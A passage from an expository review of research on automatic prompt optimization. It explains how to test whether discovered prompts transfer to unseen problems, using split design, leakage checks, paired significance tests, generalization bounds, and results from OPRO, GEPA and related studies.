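Of 19 searches, 17 returned a revised prompt. On average, these prompts gained 7.9 percentage points on the selection set and 5.2 on the test set, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over to the test set. (The paper's discussion gives 61%, but its results work out to 66%.) The loss was small on the MMLU subjects, where the prompts gained 2.9 points on the selection sets and 2.6 on the test sets. On the other tasks, they gained 15.0 points on the selection sets and 8.9 on the test sets.

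Prompts kept two-thirds of their gain on average, but the share varied widely. Of the twelve prompts that improved on the selection set, nine also improved on the test set, and the other three each answered one fewer test question correctly. On PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini gained more on the test set (26.3 points) than on the selection set (23.3). On the hearsay task, the same model rose from 76% to 96% on the selection set but only from 71% to 73% (35 to 36 of 49 questions) on the test set.

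Mitra and Mahmud looked more closely at the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini by taking the prompt from the first round of one search and running the next two rounds ten times. In five of these runs, GPT-5, which revised the prompts, received a report on the questions that its last revision had fixed or broken. In the other five, it did not. Accuracy on the selection set rose by an average of 4.8 points with the reports and 2.4 without them. On the test set, which contained new questions, it fell by an average of 5.3 and 5.7 points, respectively. Since all ten runs began with the same revised prompt, they may share its weaknesses.

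### Recoveries, regressions and churn

A change in accuracy does not reveal how many answers changed. Mitra and Mahmud therefore compare the results question by question. A recovery is a question that the model got wrong with the old prompt and right with the new one. A regression is the opposite. If R is the number of recoveries and G the number of regressions, then:

- **Net change** = R − G
- **Churn** = R + G

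With GPT-4o-mini on the hearsay test, the revised prompt produced eight recoveries and nine regressions, so 17 of the 49 outcomes changed for a net loss of one question. The study covered nine combinations of model and benchmark, counting MMLU as one benchmark. In five of them, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the size of the net change.

If a prompt has elicited a skill, recoveries should far outnumber regressions. GPT-4.1 Mini followed this pattern on IFBench, with twelve recoveries and two regressions, and on PUPA, with ten recoveries and no regressions. When the two nearly balance, as on the hearsay test, the prompt has probably changed how the model reaches its decisions without making them more reliable. Someone who looked only at the recoveries could easily mistake this change for a newly revealed skill.

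A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. Researchers can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but Zadenoori and colleagues note that outputs can still vary because of small differences in how the processors carry out calculations and how the system groups requests. They therefore ran each prompt three times on every requirement and took the majority answer.

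Mitra and Mahmud reran two unchanged prompts to measure this effect. On IFBench, one of 42 outcomes changed, compared with ten in a separate run with a revised prompt. The revision therefore probably caused most of those ten changes, although a single rerun gives only a rough estimate of the noise. On AIME, GPT-4o-mini solved four of the 30 problems the first time and three the second. The three prompts that improved on the selection set but got worse on the test set also each got only one fewer test question right. Those drops could be noise, so they are better evidence that the gains failed to transfer than that the prompts did harm.

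### Test problems that enter the search

The simplest way a split can fail is that test problems end up in the feedback set. Mitra and Mahmud did this deliberately on the hearsay task, using an earlier version of their search. The model answered 44 of the 64 test questions correctly before the search, 47 after a search that excluded those questions, and 61 (95%) after a search that gave them to GPT-5 as feedback. They ran each condition only once, but the difference is large. Since the model gained only three correct answers when the questions were withheld, most of the gain of 17 probably came from guidance that fitted those particular questions.

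A researcher who reads the errors on the test set and then edits the prompt has turned the test set into a feedback set, even if no program used it in the search. Mitra and Mahmud report an example from Trace2Policy, a system that refines written decision rules. In the first round of revising the rules for the hearsay task, a human curator also read errors on the held-out questions. Later scores on those questions therefore cannot show how the rules perform on new questions.

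Researchers can also turn a test set into a selection set by scoring several prompts on it and reporting the best. Zadenoori and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the search's winning prompt on the test set. Researchers can make the same mistake when choosing between search methods. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the variant of GEPA that merges candidates gained 13.3 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the ordinary version. With Qwen3 8B, the ordinary version did better, gaining 9.6 points compared with 7.2 for the variant. Anyone who uses these test scores to pick the better version for each model needs new problems to measure how well that version performs.

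Alarm thresholds and other settings, like prompts, need to be chosen without using the test data. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models acting as judges can find facts missing from AI-written notes of medical consultations. The researchers acknowledge that they set the alarm thresholds for their two best methods after seeing the evaluation data. None of the thresholds from their benchmark carried over to notes from commercial products. One of the two methods outperformed the ordinary judges on those notes, but only after the researchers recalibrated it.

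### Related problems on both sides

Even a new problem is a poor test if the search included a closely related one. Fox and colleagues had to deal with this in their benchmark, which evaluated judges on 495 pairs of notes, each consisting of a correct note and a copy with one error. The pairs came from only 112 consultations, and pairs from the same consultation share a transcript, a correct note and a list of facts. If the researchers had split the pairs at random, a prompt could have included a patient's allergy from one pair and helped a judge find the error in another.

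They therefore assigned each consultation as a whole to a single set. In their main experiment with GEPA, they used 45 consultations for feedback, 20 for selection and 47 for testing. They fixed the test set before the search began and used it once, at the end. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the correct one, counting ties as half, so that guessing would score 50%.

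The first search aimed to improve a prompt that checks a note against a list of facts, one by one. The winning prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the selection set but 2.3 points lower on the test set. The 95% interval for the test result, −7.4 to +2.7 points, includes a small gain but excludes one of 5.2 points. The selection result was already weak evidence, because the new prompt did better in eight comparisons and worse in three, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 23% of the time.

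The second search was for a prompt that judges a whole note at once. The winning prompt met a preset criterion on the selection set but gained only 0.4 points on the test set. The original prompt's score on a single run varies by about six points either way, so this gain is indistinguishable from zero. Similarly, the winning prompt from an earlier, exploratory search wrongly flagged two of 22 correct notes (9%) during development but 22% of correct notes in unseen data.

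The exploratory prompt also shows that a failure to transfer can understate a model's ability. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which requires a lot of intermediate work. Fox and colleagues had run all their searches with the model's extended reasoning switched off. In that setting, the prompt scored 54.6% on the test pairs with missing facts, barely better than guessing. With reasoning switched on and the wording unchanged, it scored 66.9%. Without extended reasoning, the model had been unable to follow the prompt properly.

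Even a careful split between search and test data may not keep the test data from the people who design the method. Fox and colleagues searched for prompts and also designed a checking procedure by hand. Ten of the consultations they used while developing that procedure also appear in the test set. No search program had used those ten, so they were still new for testing GEPA's prompts, but they were not entirely new for testing the checking procedure.

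The right unit for a split depends on what the problems have in common. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, compared prompts that extract information from hospital discharge summaries, and split the data by hospital admission. Murin kept a list of the admissions in each set, with a digital fingerprint to reveal any later change, used the 150 held-out summaries once, and did not edit the prompts afterwards. Each admission has only one summary, but a patient may be admitted several times, so splitting by admission does not in itself prevent summaries about the same patient from ending up in different sets.

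No split can remove problems from the model's original training. Zadenoori and colleagues checked for memorization by having their models continue the text of requirements and comparing the results with the real text. The average similarity was low, between 0.10 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes word-for-word memorization less likely, although a model could have memorized how to classify a requirement without being able to reproduce its text.

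### Searching the prompt for copied text

Researchers can also check the finished prompt for text taken from the problems. Mitra and Mahmud searched the benchmark's questions and answer options for every sequence of eight consecutive words in each returned prompt. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had no matches. The other three matched on either a standard mathematical phrase or a pattern of "true" and "false" from a set of answer options.

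A prompt can share a phrase with the test questions without the search having copied it. One prompt for college mathematics contained the phrase "the set of all finite subsets of R", which appears in the file of test questions but not in the training file. GPT-5 had no access to the test questions during the search, so the match is probably a coincidence. Researchers who find a more suspicious match can remove the affected questions and recalculate the test score.

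The absence of matches is also weak evidence, since the method finds only exact copies of at least eight words. It would miss a list of short cues, each followed by its answer, or a story retold with different names. Mitra and Mahmud tried to prevent retelling by telling GPT-5 that changing "Linda and her editors" to "Sarah and her colleagues" still counts as copying, but they had no separate check that GPT-5 followed the instruction. A more reliable safeguard is to test the prompt on problems written after the search ends, because the search could not have copied them in any form.

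## What success on unseen problems rules out

If a search had no access to the test answers, the prompt it returns can contain them only by luck. An improvement on the test set that is too large to be luck therefore rules out answer leakage. The prompt must work through something the search problems and the test problems have in common. That could be a skill the prompt elicits, but it could also be a pattern in the correct answers or a method the prompt spells out.

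### How many answers a prompt can hold

The answer key to a test of 100 four-option questions takes 200 bits, two for each question. If the model's vocabulary has 32,768 (2¹⁵) tokens, each token in a prompt can carry up to 15 bits. Fourteen tokens can carry up to 210 bits, so a search that used the test's answers could in principle encode all of them in a prompt the length of a short sentence.

The calculation assumes a model that can decode such a prompt, and an ordinary model would not turn most 14-token strings into the matching answer key. But a short prompt can still leak answers, because a search can raise the score without encoding the whole key. Ten tokens could encode 75 of the answers, and guessing the other 25 would bring the expected score to about 81. The hearsay test that Mitra and Mahmud deliberately exposed to their search had 64 yes-or-no questions, so five tokens could have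 encoded all the answers.

Now suppose the search ended before anyone wrote the test, the correct options are in random order, and the model cannot do the task. Whichever prompt the search returned, the model's expected score is 25, and its probability of scoring 40 or more is about 0.07%. A prompt of a thousand tokens does no better than one of ten, because although it is long enough to contain the answers, they were not available during the search.

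These odds apply to a single prompt. If a researcher runs 1,000 prompts on the test and the model's guesses under each are independent of its guesses under the others, the probability that at least one prompt scores 40 or more is about 50%. The researcher must therefore choose one prompt before running the test. For their final two searches, Fox and colleagues decided in advance to save the winning prompt for use only if it beat the original on the held-out consultations, and they saved neither winner.

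### The margin of error for one frozen prompt

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. Latent skill concerns the model's average score over that population, which the test score only estimates.

A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. With n independent questions, each scored from 0 to 1, the probability of an error of t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% and solving for t gives the margin for one frozen prompt:

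Margin = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

The margin of error on a test score is about 25 percentage points for 30 questions, 19 for 49, and 3.7 for 1,319, the size of the test set in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. GPT-4.1 Mini solved 15 of the 30 test problems with the prompt that Mitra and Mahmud's search returned for AIME, so its average on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

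Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any true average. Miller's intervals, which rely on a normal approximation, are narrower. For a score of 50% on 30 questions, their margin is 18 points instead of 25, but the approximation is reliable only when there are many questions.

Running each question several times reduces the uncertainty in a score less than adding questions does. Miller attributes this uncertainty to the choice of questions and to randomness in the model's answers. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, and unlimited repetition would remove two-thirds of the score's variance. On the same assumption, the 150 answers that Agrawal and colleagues collected by running AIME's 30 problems five times each are about as informative as one run on 64 problems.

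Miller also advises against reducing noise by setting the temperature to zero. If a model would get one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, then at zero it always gets the first right and the second wrong. This removes the randomness in the answers but increases the differences between questions.

All these margins assume that the questions are independent. Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get the whole group wrong. On DROP, a reading benchmark with such groups, Miller found that accounting for them made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was only as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

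### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

Evidence of a latent skill is an improvement over a baseline prompt, so the uncertainty in the difference matters more than the uncertainty in either score. Researchers usually run both prompts on the same questions. Let A be the score on a question with one prompt and B the score with the other. The variance of the average difference is then:

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

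The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the model tends to succeed on the same questions with either prompt. That is the usual case, because some questions are simply harder than others. An unpaired test omits this term, as though each prompt had its own random set of questions. If the two variances are equal and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, including the covariance halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

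Suppose that a new prompt raises a model's score from 50 to 60 out of 100. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that two equally good prompts would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time. It gives the same value whether the new prompt fixed ten answers and broke none or fixed 35 and broke 25. A paired test gives about 0.002 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the unpaired test understates the evidence for improvement in the first case and overstates it in the second. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts for classifying documents, calls an unpaired test both invalid and less powerful for this kind of comparison.

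McNemar's exact test is the paired test for right-or-wrong answers. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses it to compare that model with another. The test ignores questions that both systems get right or both get wrong. If neither system is better, each remaining question is equally likely to favor either one. For two prompts with R recoveries and G regressions, the p-value is the probability that R + G fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as R to G.

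Mitra and Mahmud's counts allow this calculation for GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Benchmark | Recoveries | Regressions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| IFBench | 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| MMLU, six subjects | 17 | 8 | 0.11 |
| Hearsay | 7 | 6 | 1.0 |
| AIME | 3 | 4 | 1.0 |

None of the four GPT-4o-mini results has a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance alone about 37% of the time, so the PUPA result is much more secure than the IFBench one.

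Small tests can miss real improvements. Even if a new prompt solves every problem the old one solved, it must solve at least six more to bring the p-value below 0.05. On a single run of 30 problems, six more is a gain of 20 percentage points. A prompt that truly adds ten points would usually not reach significance, so a non-significant result on AIME is weak evidence that a prompt does not transfer.

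Larger tests can detect smaller gains. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* estimates the difference between two prompts to within 1.2 to 2.4 points on 1,001 documents and about 0.35 points on 38,377. For partial scores, researchers can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes into account both the size and direction of each difference. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) applies it to a system that researches questions and writes cited answers. The prompt search used a selection set of 24 tasks. The researchers then ran the original and winning prompts on 500 tasks about topics absent from the search. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a highly significant gain. The gain was larger on the selection set, which the researchers attribute to choosing a winner from a few noisily scored tasks.

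### A guarantee from the search data alone

The search data can also limit how much a prompt's score will fall on new problems, if the number of possible prompts is small enough. For one prompt fixed in advance, the probability that its score on m search problems is too high by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). With N possible prompts, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most N times as large. Setting that total to 5% and solving for t gives:

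Margin = √((ln N + ln(1/0.05)) / (2m))

With 95% confidence, no prompt's true average is more than this margin below its search score. This holds for whichever prompt the search returns, even if the search had access to every answer and tried every prompt.

For prompts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, N is 32,000¹⁰. The margin is about 103 percentage points for 50 search problems, 45 for 262 and 23 for 1,000. The first margin is vacuous because no score can fall by more than 100 points. As in the answer-key example, a prompt could contain the answers to all 50 problems and be useless on new ones. Ten tokens can carry almost 150 bits, and the answers to 50 four-way questions take up only 100. The answers to 1,000 questions take up 2,000 bits, so most of a high score must come from something other than stored answers.

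Longer prompts need more search problems, consistent with Yu and colleagues' result. Soft prompts have far more capacity. A single learned vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, could in principle hold 65,536 bits, enough to store the answers to 32,768 four-choice questions.

Test data give much tighter guarantees than search data. For a ten-token prompt, the search-data guarantee needs about 21,000 problems to reach a margin of five points, while a separate test set for one frozen prompt needs only about 740. The search-data guarantee mainly helps explain why short prompts often transfer, and is also useful when every labeled example went into the search.

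### Bounds that favor likely prompts

Counting every string of ten tokens is wasteful, because most are gibberish that a sensible search would never return. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the count with a probability for each prompt, known as the prior. A language model can supply these probabilities. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use this version, where P is the prior probability of the chosen prompt and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails:

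True error ≤ search error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1))

The term ln(1/P) is the prompt's penalty, which is smaller for likelier prompts. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 1 in 20, the margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.63 for 50 search problems and 0.14 for 1,000, compared with 1.03 and 0.23 from the plain count. The prior must be fixed without using the data in the bound, so it cannot make the penalty small for an unseen answer key. Under any prior, a list of 100 random four-way answers has an average penalty of at least 200 bits.

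Akinwande and colleagues tested the bound on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text prompt for each class and choosing the closest match. Their search built these prompts one token at a time, always adding the token that most improved accuracy on the training images. The prior came from the language model LLaMA-7B. The table gives results for the larger of two versions of CLIP.

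| Dataset | Source of prompts | Training error | Test error | Bound from counting | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | search | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | search | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | search | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | written by hand | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

The researchers also replaced some of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones. A large neural network whose weights are trained can memorize random labels, but the prompts could not. As the share of random labels grew, accuracy fell on both training and test images. The prompts had five tokens for each of ten classes, which can carry about 780 bits, while the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take up about 166,000 bits. The prompts' accuracy with the true labels must therefore come mostly from what CLIP already represents about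 images, although 780 bits could convey helpful descriptions of the classes.

With only 20 images per class, the PAC-Bayes bound for CIFAR-10 rose to 63.4%, although the test error was 13.8%. A classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features had a lower test error, 3.8%, but a bound of 259%. So a vacuous bound means only that the search data cannot guarantee success on new data, and is not evidence that a prompt or classifier will fail.

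Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the bound. It assumes that CLIP was not trained on the images used in the prompt search, which outsiders cannot check because CLIP's training data are not public. It also covers only the reliability of the prompt's score. It doesn't explain the origin of the skill or why good prompts exist, which depend on what CLIP learned in training.

Prompt searches often use far fewer examples than these image datasets provide. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, note that the earlier approach gives vacuous bounds with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They made the prior more informative by first giving the language model a text about the task, so it would assign higher probabilities to relevant prompts. They also used a different PAC-Bayes formula, which gives a tighter bound when the search error is low.

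The experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify online comments as hate speech or not. An automatic search ran for 200 steps on 150–300 examples. In most runs it minimized the bound, but in one it minimized only the search error. The bounds hold with 90% confidence.

| Search minimized | Text given to the prior | Search error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Description of the task | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
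| Bound | None | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88.2% |
| Bound | Description of the task | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Bound | Text fitted to prompts from an earlier search | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

The prompt "Is this hate speech?" has the best bound, 0.468. Given the task description, it takes only about 25 bits to encode, too few to record the answers to more than 25 yes-or-no questions. The prompt with the lowest search error was much longer, listing characteristics such as race and religion and mentioning an intent to cause harm. Its test error was higher than those of the two best prompts. This would be expected if the extra wording fitted details of the search examples, but the 95% intervals for all the test errors overlap.

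A bound of 46.8% is far above the measured test error of 11.2% and only slightly better than the 50% error of a coin toss. Madras and colleagues concede that it may be too loose to be useful. The bounds are also not strictly comparable with one another, because the search tested promising prompts on more examples. When the researchers recalculated all the bounds as if every prompt had been tested on the same number of examples, the bound computed without a text for the prior fell from 88.2% to 73.4%, and the best one was still 46.8%.

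### What a finite test can certify

A precise average on one test set is weak evidence of how a model will perform on problems of another kind. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when an evaluator can infer a model's performance on a whole family of tasks from a limited number of tests. If the tests are random samples from one distribution of problems, the evaluator can estimate the average performance on that distribution without knowing anything about how the model works. The transfer test relies on this favorable case when its test problems come from the same source as the search problems.

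An evaluator needs more samples when the claim covers several distributions, which Wu and colleagues call environments. If k environments have nothing in common, estimating the average in each to within ε takes on the order of k/ε² samples. Their proof uses single-question environments where the model's probability of success is slightly above or slightly below one half. Success in one environment gives no information about the next, so the evaluator must sample each separately. At a precision of five percentage points, 1/ε² is 400, so ten such environments take on the order of 4,000 samples.

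Overlapping environments require fewer samples because the evaluator can reuse the same ones. For example, if a pool has equal numbers of algebra and geometry problems, an evaluator can estimate a model's score on an exam with 80% algebra by giving each algebra result a weight of 1.6 and each geometry result 0.4. Wu and colleagues show that the number of samples needed depends mainly on how uneven these weights have to be, and only logarithmically on the number of environments. Evaluating a hundred exams with between 20% and 80% algebra would therefore take far fewer samples than testing each one separately. But an evaluator can't estimate how a prompt would perform on chemistry by reweighting algebra and geometry results.

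Some claims about skill are stronger than any claim about average performance. "The model can add" may mean that it adds every pair of numbers correctly, or that it makes at most a given number of mistakes. Wu and colleagues prove that an evaluator who can only ask questions cannot in general certify such a claim, even for simple, highly structured systems. They consider Boolean circuits, which take a string of n zeros and ones and output a single bit, where 1 represents a failure.

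One circuit in the proof never fails. The other fails only on a randomly placed block of W consecutive inputs. There are about a million possible 20-bit inputs, so if W is 201, an evaluator who tests 1,304 inputs has only about a 25% chance of finding a failure. If the tests find no failure, the two circuits give the same results. The failures affect only about 0.02% of all inputs, so they barely change the average, but they make a claim of perfect performance false.

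Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks, including the transformers used in current language models, but they have not proved this. They also give an exception, parity functions, which check whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a system computes some parity function, a wrong function has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving correct answers on ten random inputs. This inference depends mostly on the evaluator's prior knowledge that errors must be widespread, which a language model's score with a frozen prompt does not provide.

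## How far discovered prompts have transferred in experiments

The unseen problems in a transfer test may differ from the search problems only in their details, or they may cover new topics, be harder or come from another dataset. Success can support a broader claim about skill when the unseen problems are less similar to the search problems.

| The test uses | What success adds to the claim |
|---|---|
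| New problems from the same dataset | The model can solve problems of this kind in this format |
| New topics | The improvement does not depend on facts about the topics in the search |
| Harder or altered versions of the task | The model can apply the skill outside the range of the search problems |
| Other datasets that call for the same skill | The improvement does not depend on one dataset's style or answer format |
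| Other models | The prompt does not depend on a peculiarity of one model |

When a prompt transfers to similar problems but not to less similar ones, its success on the similar problems still counts. For example, if a prompt helps a model add two-digit numbers but not ten-digit numbers, the model can still add two-digit numbers.

### OPRO and school mathematics

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO ("Optimization by PROmpting"), an influential early search method. At each step, one language model, the optimizer, reads the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, and three example problems with their answers, then writes eight new instructions. Another model, the scorer, tries each new instruction on the search problems. A full run takes 200 steps, producing up to 1,600 instructions.

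For GSM8K, the researchers drew about 262 (3.5%) of the 7,473 training problems and used them throughout the search. They then ran the resulting instructions on all 1,319 test problems. The main scorer, Google's PaLM 2-L, had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers placed each instruction at the start of the model's answer and had the model continue from there.

PaLM 2-L solved 34.0% of the test problems with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", a well-known phrase from earlier work. With OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", it solved 80.2%, or about 111 more problems than with the older phrase. The instruction contains no arithmetic or answers, so PaLM 2-L must already have been able to solve many problems that it failed without an instruction.

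The 80.2% is probably slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues used test accuracy to choose which instruction to report for each pair of optimizer and scorer. But luck could account for only part of the gain. If all 1,600 instructions had a true accuracy of 71.8% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 76% on average, well short of 80.2%. An instruction from the first few steps, "Let's do the math!", also did well, with 78.2% on the search problems and 76.3% on the test set.

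The researchers repeated the experiment on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. They used a fifth of each task's examples for the search, at most 50, and tested on the rest. With PaLM 2-L, the discovered instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 tasks. With text-bison, another Google model, they beat it by that margin on 15.

On these tasks, accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the search examples than on the test examples. Yang and colleagues did not normally use a selection set, but in two experiments they set one aside, equal in size to the search set, and scored the instructions on it every three steps. Accuracy on the two sets rose and fell together. They conclude that overfitting does little harm if it inflates every instruction's score by a similar amount, because the best instruction on the search data will still be among the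 best on new data. This is a good reason to choose an instruction by its search score, but that score would still be too high as a measure of how well the model can do the task.

### Repeating OPRO with smaller models

In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) ran the GSM8K experiment on Gemini-Pro and four smaller models, using each model as both optimizer and scorer. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

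| Model | "Let's think step by step" | The same phrase with two worked examples | OPRO's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama-2-13b | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama-2-70b | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

On three of the four smaller models, OPRO's instruction did worse than both alternatives, most likely because these models were poor at writing instructions rather than because good instructions failed to transfer. The best instruction Llama-2-13b found was the fragment "Let's think about". When Zhang and colleagues tried different wordings of the request asking this model to write instructions, the accuracy of the resulting instruction ranged from 10.4% to 31.2%.

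A stronger optimizer can find better instructions for the same kind of scorer. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, used GPT-3.5 to write instructions for Llama-2-7b-chat. On four Big-Bench Hard tasks, the smaller model averaged 42.1% with OPRO's instructions and 31.3% with "Let's think step by step". It evidently had more ability than it would have shown with prompts it found itself.

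However, the gain disappeared for one model when Tang and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt. Llama-2-7b-chat then scored 36.5% with OPRO's instructions and 36.6% with no instruction. The instructions still helped Llama-3-8b-instruct, a newer model, which scored 59.0% with them and 54.9% without. An experimenter who compares a discovered prompt only with a bare question may therefore credit the search with bringing out a skill that a couple of examples would have brought out just as well.

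### Correct answers in the wrong format

A gain on new problems from the same dataset does not show which skill improved. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) examined this question with two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. It compared a one-line prompt, a prompt written by a person, and the results of two searches that started from the one-line prompt. One search used GEPA, and the other used SkillOpt, which builds up a document of advice through small edits, keeping only those that raise the score on a selection set.

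The researchers used 150 problems from each dataset for feedback and up to 100 for selection. They tested on 500 questions from HotpotQA and 250 from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. HotpotQA scores measure how closely an answer's words match the reference answer, and MATH-500 scores are the percentage of problems solved correctly.

| Prompt | HotpotQA, DeepSeek | HotpotQA, Qwen | MATH-500, DeepSeek | MATH-500, Qwen |
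|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 81.5 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| GEPA | 80.9 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| SkillOpt | 75.3 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Written by a person | 79.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 |

Neither search helped on HotpotQA. With Qwen, GEPA returned the original line. SkillOpt raised Qwen's selection score from 62.0 to 77.6 but lowered its test score by 3.2 points. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt's one accepted edit encouraged fuller answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the reference answer was "8,211", and the scoring program penalized the extra words. Agrawal and colleagues got large gains on HotpotQA with a system that had to find the relevant articles. In this experiment, each question came with the necessary paragraphs, so the models had less to gain from better instructions.

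GEPA's gains on MATH-500 transferred, and they were too large to attribute to chance. Giummarra and colleagues read every DeepSeek answer whose score had changed. Eighteen had gone from being marked wrong to being marked right, and four had gone the other way. In 12 of the 18, DeepSeek had originally reached its 4,096-token limit without giving a final answer. In the other six, its original answer was mathematically correct, but the scoring program had rejected the format, such as 106 instead of 106°. GEPA's prompt told the model to output only the final answer and specified the format.

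The researchers found no case in which the prompt corrected faulty mathematics. They could not inspect the reasoning behind the 12 unfinished answers, so the prompt may have helped with some of those problems in other ways. In the other six, it revealed no new mathematical ability. A transfer test based only on correct answers would have counted all 18 as evidence of latent skill.

Qwen's gain is harder to interpret. It had 22 recoveries and three regressions, and its score on 52 intermediate algebra problems rose from 63.5% to 92.3%. Timeouts do not explain the gain, because one request timed out with each prompt. But GEPA's prompt for Qwen also contains many rules about format and finishing on time, and the researchers do not claim that the model's reasoning improved.

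### New topics

A prompt search can pick up facts about the topics of its example problems. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* limits the value of such facts by testing prompts on different topics. The researchers grouped tasks by source article and assigned each group to a single set. The feedback and selection sets had 24 tasks each, on 12 topics, and the 500 test tasks covered 254 other topics.

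In the tested system, GPT-5.4 plans the research, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. GEPA revised the planning and search prompts, using GPT-5.5 to write the new versions. Incorrect answers scored zero, and correct answers received a weighted average of four citation measures: whether the links work, whether the sources are relevant, whether they support the specific claims, and whether the numbering is right.

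The researchers also tried the winning prompts on the feedback questions themselves and on new questions about the same topics, so readers can directly compare the gains on questions more and less similar to those used in the search.

| Questions | Number | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Selection set | 24 | 0.202 |
| Feedback set | 24 | 0.090 |
| New questions on the feedback topics | 96 | 0.112 |
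| New questions on new topics | 500 | 0.079 |

The gain fell from 0.112 on the old topics to 0.079 on the new ones, a small drop that may be due to chance, since there were only 96 questions on the old topics. Two further searches with the same settings gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the new topics, so the improvement did not depend on one lucky search. In the first search, 287 of the 500 tasks improved, but 147 got worse and 66 stayed the same.

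Nearly half the words in the winning prompts were a list of facts and answers copied from the feedback questions. This list was useless on new topics, and it did not help on the feedback questions either. The system answered about 92% of them correctly with both the original and the winning prompts. It had missed only about two of the 24 questions with the original prompts, so the list could not have helped much. An answer list could matter much more on a task that the model usually fails.

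The improvement that transferred was mostly in the citations. On 200 of the test tasks, the scores for working links, relevant sources and supported claims each rose by about 0.09, while the share of correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%. The new prompts include instructions to put one claim in each citation and to check that the cited page supports it. The result is therefore better evidence of careful citation than of skill at finding the right answer.

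When the researchers removed the copied answers and kept the general rules, the prompts still gained 0.047 on 100 test tasks, compared with 0.083 for the full prompts. The sample was too small to show whether the difference was real. In a separate comparison, they varied the feedback GPT-5.5 received. Prompts from searches with feedback on each measure gained 0.075 on new topics, while those from searches with only the overall score lost 0.021. Each average covers only two searches, but the results suggest that a prompt writer needs to know what went wrong to find a rule that works elsewhere.

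### Harder versions of the same task

A prompt may include rules that suit only easy problems. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two tasks from Big-Bench Hard, logical deduction (working out the order of several objects from clues) and tracking shuffled objects (following a series of swaps). They searched for prompts on problems with three objects and tested them on problems with five and seven. They also searched for prompts on GSM8K and tested those on SVAMP and MultiArith, two other sets of arithmetic problems.

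During the searches, Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems and GPT-4o rewrote the prompts. The tests used four other models. The table gives accuracy calculated from the researchers' results, averaged across those four models and, for each search method, across four separate searches. TextGrad and REVOLVE are earlier methods, and the baseline is a fixed instruction to reason step by step.

| Test problems | Baseline | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
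|---|---|---|---|---|
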